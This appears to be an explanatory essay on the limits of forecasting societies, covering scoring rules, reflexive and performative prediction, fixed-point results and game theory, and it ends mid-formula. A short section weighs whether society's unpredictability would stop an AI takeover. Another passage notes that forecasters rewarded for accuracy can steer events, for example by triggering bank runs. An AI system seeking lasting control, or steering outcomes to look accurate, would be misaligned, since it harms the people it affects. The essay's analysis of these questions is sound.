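# Whether anyone, even a superintelligence, could forecast how people, firms and governments will act together

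## What it would mean to predict a society

Social forecasting is the attempt to state in advance, usually as a probability, what people, firms and governments will do. Central banks forecast inflation, intelligence agencies forecast wars, and pollsters forecast elections. Their record is mixed, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long disagreed about why. Some blame thin data and weak methods, which a better forecaster could fix. Others think no forecaster could predict a society, because its members form their own expectations, react to each other's plans and invent things nobody has yet thought of. The disagreement has practical importance now that machines may become far more intelligent than people.

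### Four things to ask of a forecaster

Suppose engineers have designed a new kind of chip. A government must decide whether to license it for sale. Two rival firms must decide whether to build it, and neither wants to pay for a factory if the government will refuse the licence or the other firm will start selling the chip first. Buyers must decide whether to buy the chips already on the market or wait. Meanwhile, a forecasting group publishes a 70% probability that the government will grant the licence by the end of the year, and everyone involved reads it.

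A forecast of the exact path of this affair would have to give the day the licence comes through, which firm breaks ground first, what it charges and how many buyers hold off each month. An error in even one date would make it wrong. Forecasting a single event, such as whether the government will grant the licence by 31 December, is far less demanding.

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability. The forecaster might put 20% on both firms building the chip, 50% on only one building it and 30% on neither. A single outcome can hardly show such a forecast to be wrong, so judging it requires comparing many similar forecasts with what happened.

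The last target is an end state, such as whether chips of this kind will be in general use in ten years, whoever makes them and however the licensing goes. End states can be easier to forecast than the paths that lead to them. We can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, even if we can't predict any of its bounces. The path can also be easier to forecast than the end state, as when a marble rolls along a narrow ridge for a while and then falls to a side nobody could have predicted. Showing that the path can't be forecast therefore doesn't by itself show that the outcome can't be.

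Arguments that a society can't be predicted also differ in whether they apply in principle or only in practice. Something is unpredictable in principle if no forecaster could predict it, whatever its intelligence, data or computing power, and unpredictable in practice if no existing forecaster can. Comets, for example, were unpredictable in practice until the eighteenth century. A long list of failed forecasts is evidence only of unpredictability in practice.

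Forecasts can improve a great deal without becoming certain, as weather forecasts have. A proof that rules out certainty about the chip licence doesn't rule out a forecaster who beats every human expert on it. We need a way to score forecasts to see how much room there is between what experts can do now and certainty.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, defines it for a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25.

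Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to state the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that unsquared distances would instead reward extreme answers of 0 or 1.

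Kolassa also splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the first term is the penalty for poor calibration. Kolassa calls this term "reliability", though a high value is bad. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens overall, and peaks at 0.25 when the event happens half the time.

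Suppose three people forecast the chance that a government will grant each of ten licence applications, and it grants five. Ann says 50% for every application. Ben gives 80% to five he considers promising and 20% to the rest; the government grants four of the promising five and one of the others. Cleo picks the same five as Ben but gives them 100% and the rest 0%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
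|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but uninformative, while Ben's are both calibrated and useful. Cleo knows as much as Ben but is overconfident, and still scores better than Ann. A firm that builds a factory because Cleo gave a 100% forecast unknowingly takes a one-in-five risk that the forecast is wrong.

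*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports calibration separately because of cases like Cleo's. It sorts forecasts into ten bands and compares the average stated probability in each band with the share of events that happened. The paper tests AI agents on 287 questions about economics, politics, technology and other fields. The best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%, giving it a Brier score of roughly 0.17, where 0 is perfect. On the small set of 54 questions that people were also betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading agents did about as well as the market price.

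Good judgment can reduce the (p − q)² term in the expected score to zero, but it can't reduce q(1 − q), which is the irreducible error. If 80% is the best probability anyone could reach with the available information, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.16 on that question. Better information can lower this error by showing which of the 80% cases are really 95% cases and which are closer to 50%. Much of the dispute about predicting societies is about how large the irreducible error is, and whether it is large for the questions that matter.

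### Laplace's intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that everything could in principle be predicted. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace included people in this, because he held that even the freest will needs a motive to move it. On his view, a minister's decision about a licence follows from earlier causes as strictly as an orbit does.

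Laplace took astronomy as his model of prediction. People had once seen comets as signs of divine anger. Then Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one object and announced its return. Alexis Clairaut calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted the 1759 date to within about a month. Laplace thought that a molecule of air moves just as regularly as a comet, and that only our ignorance makes it look different. For him, probability measures partly that ignorance and partly what we do know. He expected the human mind to remain forever "infinitely removed" from the intellect he described.

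Laplace's claim assumes complete knowledge of the laws, complete data and unlimited calculation, without establishing that anything could have all three. He also does not place the intellect in the world it computes, whereas the physicist David Wolpert's theorems about forecasting devices depend on the device being part of the world it forecasts. And unlike the comet in Clairaut's prediction, buyers and ministers can read a forecast and act on it, as the economist Oskar Morgenstern objected in 1928.

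### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave what is probably the most useful list of reasons why societies might differ from comets. He was challenging the authority of managers and officials who justify their power by claiming to know how people will behave. He thought their record was poor and cited, among other examples, Smyth and Ash's finding that sophisticated economic forecasts for the rich countries of the OECD had done worse than simple rules, such as assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. But MacIntyre wanted to show that the problem was more fundamental than bad economics, and he traced it to four "sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs" (quoted in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*).

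MacIntyre began with radically new concepts. Following Karl Popper, he argued that nobody can predict the invention of the wheel without describing a wheel, which would mean inventing it. The designers of the chip may be using an idea that no forecaster could have written down ten years earlier.

MacIntyre also argues that undecided choices limit prediction. While I am still making up my mind, I cannot predict what I will decide. Somebody else might predict it for me, but MacIntyre replied that the observer has undecided choices too, and some of them will affect mine. For example, a forecasting group that has not decided whether to publish cannot fully predict a government that will react to publication. This argument applies only to the extent that the observer influences the people being predicted. A group that keeps its forecasts private has little effect on the government, so this part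 of MacIntyre's case does not rule out forecasting the government well.

MacIntyre's next source of unpredictability is that social life resembles a game. Each chip firm tries to predict a rival that is trying to predict it, and each gains by being hard to read. The players also have reason to mislead each other, and what misleads a rival will often mislead an outside observer. Real situations are also messier than textbook games. In MacIntyre's example of a wage negotiation, some of the union leaders are looking for jobs after retirement and one of the government's representatives is thinking of running for office, so several games are going on at once. Often nobody knows in advance who the players will be. MacIntyre observed that a hobbyist replaying Gettysburg on a board can win as the Confederates because the hobbyist knows which units will turn up and where the fighting will stop, whereas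 General Lee did not even know that he was about to fight that battle.

Finally, some events are pure accidents. Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo, and William III died after his horse stumbled on a molehill. A key official in the chip case might fall ill in the week of the decision.

MacIntyre did not think that any of this refuted determinism. He imagined fully deterministic computers that simulate a wide range of human behaviour, and argued that they would face all four difficulties. They could not foresee their own undecided choices or radically new ideas, they would have the same problems predicting one another, and a power cut could still disrupt them unexpectedly. In three of the four areas, he did not claim that prediction was logically impossible. He also said he had no proof that some future genius would not overcome the limits, though he could not make sense of the suggestion. His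 list is therefore a useful guide to where unpredictability might come from, but it does not by itself show that anything is unpredictable in principle.

Other philosophers had already challenged an earlier version of the argument. *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) concluded that scientific explanation of social life was bound to fail, because social life lacks the predictability that such explanation requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this conclusion, objecting that it would leave no room for any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the original argument but held that the difficulty arises instead because people's understanding of themselves helps to make events what they are. For example, whether a crowd in a square is a protest or a festival depends partly on what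 the people in it think they are doing.

MacIntyre also insisted that much of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, colds increase in winter, and class shaped schooling in nineteenth-century Britain largely as one would expect. These regularities let people plan. But he argued that no one could make a whole society predictable, because the organisation that tried would first have to make itself predictable, and organisations that do so become rigid and stop working well. He concluded that total control of the kind Orwell imagined is impossible, but added that testimony from Auschwitz and the Gulag shows how long such a project can last before it fails.

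### Two claims about AI takeover

That warning matters for the argument about AI, where people sometimes treat the limits of prediction as protection against an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain lasting control over the future against the will of humanity. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. It would still fall far short of Laplace's intellect, because it would have finite computing power and incomplete data, and would be part of the world it was trying to forecast.

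The argument that an AI could not take over because it could not predict society depends on which of the four targets it would need to predict to gain power. The regimes MacIntyre had in mind held power for years over people whose actions they could not forecast in detail.

The other claim is that nobody can forecast whether an AI takeover will happen. This claim is about what forecasters can know, and it could be true even if a takeover were easy, just as not knowing whether a river will flood this year doesn't show that a house beside it is safe. The two claims are also in tension. If society's unpredictability reliably stopped every takeover attempt, forecasters would have good reason to predict, with some confidence, that no takeover will succeed.

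## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is reflexive if it changes the chance of what it forecasts once people learn of it. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative. For example, after the forecasting group publishes its 70% probability of a chip licence, a hesitant firm may order its factory. The minister may then find it harder to refuse the licence, or may resent the pressure and delay. Either way, publishing the forecast has changed the chance of a licence.

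### Morgenstern's argument

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, thought that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. He argued this in a 1928 book that he wrote at Harvard, where a well-known forecasting service was trying to read the business cycle from a set of curves. His argument has four steps:

1. People believe an economic forecast if it comes from a source with enough authority.
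2. Because they believe it, they change what they buy, sell or build.
3. Those changes alter the result.
4. The altered result is no longer the one in the forecast.

Morgenstern concluded that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). A forecaster could try to allow for these reactions, but people would react to the corrected forecast too, and Morgenstern saw no end to the cycle. He compared it to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each other. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that he thought the problem affected social forecasts in general and set them apart from forecasts of natural events.

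He also had more ordinary complaints. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) lists his view that economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical conclusions, and that the processes behind them were too complex. Better data and methods might one day resolve those problems, but the argument from people's reactions would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data.

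The first three steps are often true. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. But the last step doesn't follow from the others, because a forecast can change the result and still be right, sometimes because of that change.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. One of his examples, cited in Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, is a bank run in 1932. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to act in ways that make it false, as when commuters read that a road will be jammed and avoid it, so the road stays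 clear.

The bank run is a counterexample to Morgenstern's last step, but it raises a different difficulty. If depositors believe whatever a forecaster tells them, a forecast that the bank will fail would come true, and so would a forecast that it will survive. Either way, the forecaster would have caused the result instead of discovering it.

A forecast often sets off some reactions that help it come true and others that work against it. Patomäki gives the example of a credible forecast that inflation will rise. Workers ask for higher wages and companies raise prices, which adds to inflation, while the central bank takes countermeasures, which reduce it. If the wage and price increases have the larger effect, the forecast becomes more likely to be right, but a forecast of exactly 4% might not, because inflation could overshoot it. If the countermeasures have the larger effect, both forecasts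 become less accurate.

### Finding a forecast that survives its own publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. That year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts. Both papers used mathematics to answer the pessimists.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support an underdog, so the better the published forecast for her, the worse she does. If a newspaper forecasts a share p, her actual share is

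R(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

| Published forecast | Her actual share |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 48% |

If a newspaper works out the correct figure of 60% and prints it, the forecast will be wrong, because she then gets 56%. This is Morgenstern's point. But if the newspaper prints 57.1%, she gets 57.1%. We find this number by setting the forecast, p, equal to the result, 0.8 − 0.4p, which gives p = 4/7. A forecast that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

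Morgenstern's endless chain of corrections is harmless in this example. Starting from 60%, the newspaper would correct its forecast to 56%, then 57.6%, 57.0% and 57.2%. Each error is 40% as large as the one before, so the corrections close in on 57.1%. Suppose voters reacted more strongly, so that each extra point in the forecast lowered her vote by 1.5 points. A fixed point would still exist, but the corrections would move further and further from it, and the newspaper would need another way to find it.

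The forecast that she will win is also more reliable than the forecast of her share. She wins whenever the published figure is below 75%, so the newspaper that wrongly prints 60% is still right about the winner.

Simon proved that the example's result holds whenever the public's response changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The published forecast runs along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both from 0 to 100%, so the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The public's response is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If the line is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and each point where it does is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this conclusion to forecasts of several quantities at once.

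Keeping the pencil on the paper stands for continuity, the assumption that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. Given that assumption, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that publishing a forecast doesn't make a correct one impossible if it was possible in private, and that the main difficulties of forecasting a society are already present when nobody else learns of the forecast.

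A forecast that changes people's behaviour is harder to make in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it. Nobody knows this well for elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about the strength of both the underdog effect, in which voters move towards the candidate who is behind, and the bandwagon effect, in which they move towards the leader.

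Allowing for the reaction can still help, even if the allowance is imperfect. Suppose only half as many voters react as the newspaper thinks, so that the true response is 0.7 − 0.2p. Printing 57.1% then gives the candidate 58.6%, an error of 1.4 points, while printing 60% gives her 58%, an error of 2 points. But imperfect forecasts can have lasting effects when people react repeatedly. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 model of a farm market in which producers respond to price forecasts. If the public forecasts are perfect, the price swings die down and the market settles, but if they are imperfect, the price never reaches its equilibrium, the level at which nobody has reason to change plans.

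### When no single forecast is correct

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert correctly objected that Simon was wrong to treat votes as continuous. If 1,000 people vote in the example and the newspaper forecasts 571 votes for the candidate, she gets 572, and if it forecasts 572, she gets 571 (rounding to the nearest vote). No whole number is a fixed point. But the forecast misses by only one vote, so the objection gives Morgenstern little support.

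Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society. Simon's theorem does assume that the public responds continuously, and whether a real public does so has to be observed. Aubert also thought the proof unnecessary, since experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. If experience does show this, it is another reason to reject Morgenstern's conclusion.

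In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a more serious problem. In a general model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecast can change a price by revealing what the forecaster knows. Suppose only the forecaster knows whether the coming harvest will be good. If buyers don't find out, the price of grain will be 8 after a good harvest and 12 after a bad one. If they do find out, they plan to buy more if the harvest will be good and less if it will be bad, and the price is 10 either way. Buyers can infer the harvest from a forecast of 8 or 12, so the price becomes 10. If the forecast is 10 in both cases, they learn nothing from it, so the price becomes 8 or 12. No pair of forecasts is exactly right for both harvests,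 because even a tiny difference between the two would reveal the harvest. In this example the forecaster can still come very close, by forecasting 9.99 for one harvest and 10.01 for the other.

Sometimes no published forecast can be even approximately correct. Imagine a group of weak banks that will all fail unless a supervisor rescues them. The supervisor rescues every bank whose published probability of failure is above 50%, and the rescues always work. A bank therefore survives if the forecaster publishes 90% for it, but fails if the forecaster publishes 30% or exactly 50%. The true probability is always either 0% or 100%, and at least 50 percentage points away from the published one.

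Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss this case in the abstract and note that a forecaster who keeps replacing the forecast with the latest result would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Outcomes also jump in practice, because officials often act when a forecast crosses a cutoff. For example, public schools in Wisconsin use predicted graduation probabilities to decide which students get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

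This is the strongest version of Morgenstern's argument. Even a superintelligence that knew everything could not publish a correct single probability of failure for one of these banks. Yet anyone who knows the supervisor's rule and has seen the published number can say with certainty whether the bank will fail.

### Randomised forecasts

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated even in cases like this one by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose there are 1,000 weak banks. For each bank, the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes 50% if it lands heads and 50.1% if it lands tails. The supervisor rescues the banks given 50.1% and lets the others fail. About 500 banks fail, and the average forecast is 50.05%, so events with a forecast of about 50% have happened about half the time, as calibration requires.

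The coin works because forecasts that turn out too low now balance those that turn out too high. The supervisor still sees each published number and reacts to it as before, so the coin doesn't work by keeping the supervisor uncertain.

In Perdomo's method, the forecaster learns from the errors in a long series of published forecasts and doesn't need to know the supervisor's rule. Before each new forecast, the forecaster looks at how earlier ones turned out in similar cases. If forecasts near 40% have been too low and those near 60% too high, the forecaster uses a computer to find the value between them at which the weighted past errors cancel, and publishes it. Each round therefore produces a rule for turning facts about a case into a forecast. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n rules at random for each new case.

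The theorem concerns tests that a critic might use to catch the forecaster out. Write x for the known facts about a case, p for the published forecast, y for the result (1 or 0), and c(x, p) for the weight that a test gives to the case. The theorem says that, for every test in a chosen set, the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

gets close to zero as n grows. If c is always 1, this means only that the average result matches the average forecast, which is how Perdomo interprets what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani were looking for. Other tests check large banks separately from small ones, or high forecasts separately from low ones. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the simplest test and 10,000 rounds, Perdomo's formula guarantees a gap of at most about 0.08 with 95% confidence, and a million rounds would reduce this to about 0.008.

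The result requires new cases to resemble the old ones and the public to respond to a given forecast as it did before, but it doesn't require that response to be continuous. The forecaster's running record during the n rounds becomes calibrated under weaker assumptions, even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome to spoil it.

The algorithms that Perdomo uses, however, guarantee success only on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. A critic who separates the banks forecast at 50% from those forecast at 50.1% will find that every bank in the first group failed and none in the second did. Calibration is also a property of many forecasts taken together, so it guarantees nothing about a forecast for the only chip licence that a government will ever consider.

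### Calibrated but useless

Like Ann with her licence applications, the bank forecaster in effect forecasts a 50% chance of failure for every bank, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Half the banks fail, and the forecasts do not distinguish them from the banks that survive.

In the bank case the forecaster can't do better in public, since every single forecast scores 0.25 or worse. Perdomo gives another example, in which a much better score is available and the calibrated forecaster misses it. If the published probability is p, the event happens with probability

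- p + 0.01, if p is at most 0.5
- p − 0.01, if p is above 0.5

The public's reaction is tiny, but the jump at 0.5 again means there is no fixed point. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be calibrated but have a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always publishes 0 would be slightly miscalibrated but far more accurate, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time and the squared error would be 0.01.

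Forecasters who influence events can become more accurate in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning, which is fitting forecasts to the world as it is, and steering, which is moving the world to where it is easier to forecast. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy alone rewards both. For example, a forecaster with enough influence over depositors could get a perfect score by announcing which banks will fail, because the announcement would cause runs on those banks.

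So Perdomo's theorem answers Morgenstern's question by showing that public forecasts of reflexive events can be calibrated, but it doesn't show that they will be informative. How informative they are depends on how people respond. The newspaper's 57.1% in the election example is both correct and useful, while the bank forecasts are calibrated but don't help identify which bank will fail.

### When a stable forecast is hard to find

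A forecaster may know that a fixed point exists and still be unable to find it. The search is easy when the forecast is a single continuous quantity, at least if the same situation keeps recurring. The newspaper could publish 50%, see whether the result is higher or lower, and keep halving the remaining range. After ten trials, it would have located the fixed point to within a tenth of a percentage point.

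Real forecasting systems deal with many linked quantities. A bank's credit model combines hundreds of facts about each applicant, and applicants change what they report when the model changes. Researchers call such a model stable if no other model would better fit the data collected while it is in use. A stable model is the equivalent of a fixed point, because retraining it on that data gives the same model.

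In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that the difficulty of finding a stable model depends on a number ρ, which measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, relative to how sharply the error measure favours the best model. In the election example ρ is 0.4. Earlier work had shown that if ρ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard.

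PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution because a theorem like Brouwer's guarantees one. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem in the class quickly. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist, and if they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

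The problem remains hard even when the data shift linearly. It also remains hard when a rough approximation to a stable model would do, although ρ then has to exceed 1 by a fixed margin. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without assuming anything about PPAD, that a forecaster who learns about the public only by retraining and observing the results may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These results concern worst cases, so they don't show that forecasting a typical election or market is hard. A forecaster who understands why people react as they do may also not need to rely on trial and error.

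This doesn't contradict Perdomo, because Anagnostides and colleagues require one model that is stable by itself, while Perdomo allows a random mixture of forecasts, whose errors only have to balance on average. Farina and Perdomo extended the idea of mixing from forecasts to whole models, for error measures that are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), such as squared error.

| How the public responds | One stable model | A stable random mixture |
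|---|---|---|
| Weakly and continuously (ρ below 1) | Exists and is easy to find | Easy to find |
| Strongly but continuously (ρ above 1) | Exists, but finding it is PPAD-hard | Easy to find |
| With jumps | May not exist | Easy to find |

In the bank case, a forecaster who always publishes the average of all past results, instead of the latest one, might start with 50%. The bank fails, so the next forecast is 100%. That bank survives, and the following forecasts are 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%. The forecasts approach 50%, and choosing at random from a long series like this gives a nearly stable mixture.

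Each of these trials means putting a forecast into use and seeing how people react, which can be slow and expensive. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of trials needed to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and ε is the permitted error. They also found that exact stability may be unattainable even when a forecaster can get as close to it as desired, and that for some non-convex error measures, no mixture is even approximately stable.

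### When governments act on the regularities

Reflexivity can also undermine the data that forecasters learn from. Past data showed that inflation tended to be low when unemployment was high, and the reverse, a relation called the Phillips curve. Many economists in the 1960s therefore believed that governments could choose between the two. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such relations are unsafe guides to policy, because they may shift when policy starts to rely on them and people change their expectations. This argument is called the Lucas critique. For example, if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms come to expect high inflation and stop responding to it by hiring more workers. Inflation then accelerates without creating the promised jobs.

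Charles Goodhart had made a similar observation about Britain, now known as Goodhart's law. The amount of money in circulation had followed incomes and interest rates quite closely, so the authorities seemed able to use this relation to steer the economy. It broke down after reforms in 1971 removed direct controls on bank lending. Patomäki doubts that the case illustrates the law well, since the banks may have changed their behaviour because of the deregulation itself, not because officials were trying to use the relation.

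The critique concerns forecasters who extend old patterns into new conditions, but it doesn't rule out forecasting the new conditions. Lucas proposed models in which people's expectations are consistent with what the policy will do, which applies the fixed-point idea to the whole economy. Patomäki considers it implausible that people foresee a policy's effects so well. Other economists tried to measure the shifts directly. Robert Gordon argued that economists can sometimes deduce or estimate how a relation will change under a new policy, and David Hendry developed methods for detecting breaks in economic data and building them into models. Researchers have to find out case by case how far a given policy changes behaviour.

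### Would secrecy solve the problem?

A forecaster can avoid the effects of publication by telling nobody. If the newspaper works out that the candidate will get 60% and prints nothing, she gets 60%. A private forecaster who watches someone else publish probabilities for the weak banks can predict every failure. So even when there is a proof that no public forecast can be correct, an observer who stays silent may still be able to predict the event.

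Even a secret forecast can change what it forecasts once its owner acts on it. A central bank that hides its inflation forecast but raises interest rates because of it still changes inflation, and businesses can guess from the rate rise what the bank expects. Similarly, a trader can profit from a secret price forecast only by making trades that move those prices. The Lucas critique also applies to secret forecasts, because it depends on people reacting to a policy, whether or not they have seen the forecast behind it.

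Keeping a forecast secret can make it harder to get right. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding busy roads, from people who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, when enough people behave like the drivers, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is. The forecaster doesn't need to know how far people believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each mistake. When everyone behaves like the depositors, a correct public forecast can exist where no correct private one does. An observer who stays silent may be unable to tell whether a run will start, but a trusted authority can make the bank safe by announcing that it is.

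A forecaster can also influence the outcome by publishing a different forecast from the one it privately holds. In the election example, a newspaper that knew the response function could make the candidate lose by printing 80% while correctly expecting 48%.

A more honest alternative is to publish a conditional forecast, such as "this bank will fail if the supervisor does nothing and survive if the supervisor steps in". The supervisor can act on it without making it false, although only the half that matches the supervisor's choice can be checked. People who issue warnings, including warnings about AI, often mean something like this. If listeners record only "the bank will fail", a warning that saves the bank will count as a mistake.

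Reflexivity therefore rules out any guarantee that every social question has a single probability that stays correct after publication. It also means some public forecasts can be calibrated only by being uninformative. It doesn't set a general limit on what a forecaster can know, and it matters little where people can't or won't react. For example, if a town publishes a forecast of how many of its present residents will be over 70 in ten years, the forecast will have little effect on how many of them move away or die.

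## Actors who must predict each other

People can defeat a forecast they have never read by working out what the forecaster expects. Keeping a forecast secret therefore helps much less against a rival who is also trying to predict the forecaster. Morgenstern's comparison with Sherlock Holmes was about this kind of contest.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, where he can take a boat to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty chases him in another train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Holmes should get off at Canterbury if he expects Moriarty to go on to Dover. But Moriarty can follow that reasoning and stop at Canterbury, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty can anticipate that too, and more intelligence only lets each man add further steps to his reasoning.

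Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann found a way to end the regress in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave each outcome a value, which Moriarty wants to be high and Holmes wants to be low:

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | 100 (Holmes dies) | −50 (Holmes escapes abroad) |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 0 (the chase continues) | 100 (Holmes dies) |

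In their solution, each man uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60%, and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%. Moriarty's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 = 40 from going to Dover and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 from stopping at Canterbury, so he has no reason to change his plan. Holmes likewise has no reason to change his. Neither man can gain an advantage even if he knows the other's probabilities exactly.

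This ends the regress but leaves the action unpredictable. The best possible forecast that Holmes will get off at Canterbury is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This holds only if Holmes chooses in a way that nobody can predict. If he unknowingly follows a habit, someone who has studied him may predict him quite well.

Even with unlimited computing power, two opponents can't always predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that play this game with full knowledge of each other's code. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, each simulation would start another, and the process would never end. If neither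 program chooses at random, no other method would let both predict correctly either. If the second program predicts that the first will play heads, it plays tails. If the first correctly predicts that, it also plays tails, which makes the second program's prediction wrong.

### Rational players who never learn

When a player uses a mixed strategy, others can still try to predict the probability of each move. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that perfectly rational players can fail to learn even these probabilities.

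Their example is a game of matching pennies that two people, whom we can call Alice and Bob, play once a day for prizes. If both choose heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream, and if both choose tails, he buys her a milkshake. If she chooses heads and he chooses tails, she buys him a cola, and in the remaining case she buys him a snack. Each knows their own tastes but not the other's. The argument is simplest if they care only about the current day:

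1. Bob's past choices lead Alice to expect tails. She wants to match him, so she will certainly play tails. If Bob predicts well, he expects this and plays heads, which makes Alice's prediction wrong. Because she wants to match and he wants to differ, two confident predictions can't both be right.
2. If both predict well, then, at least one of them must be planning to choose at random. A perfectly rational player does this only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player. If one were even slightly better, the player would always choose it.
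3. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice will play heads with probability 12.7%. He is indifferent only if his gain from differing when she plays tails is exactly 127/873 of his gain from differing when she plays heads.
4. Bob bases his prediction on past play, and ten days of play can go in only about a million ways. So at most about a million exact ratios could make him indifferent on the eleventh day, while his tastes could produce any ratio in a continuous range. The probability that they produce one of those million is zero. The same goes for Alice, and for every other day.

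So on any given day, at least one of them is predicting badly. Players who also care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might follow long plans that are partly predictable. Foster and Young showed that if two such players both predicted well, both would have to randomise for many days in a row, which again requires their tastes to satisfy an exact equation.

Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to give each action some probability. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, and only the player who would receive that payoff knows the amount. If these amounts are small enough, then with probability one somebody never learns to predict, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average of

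(p − q)²

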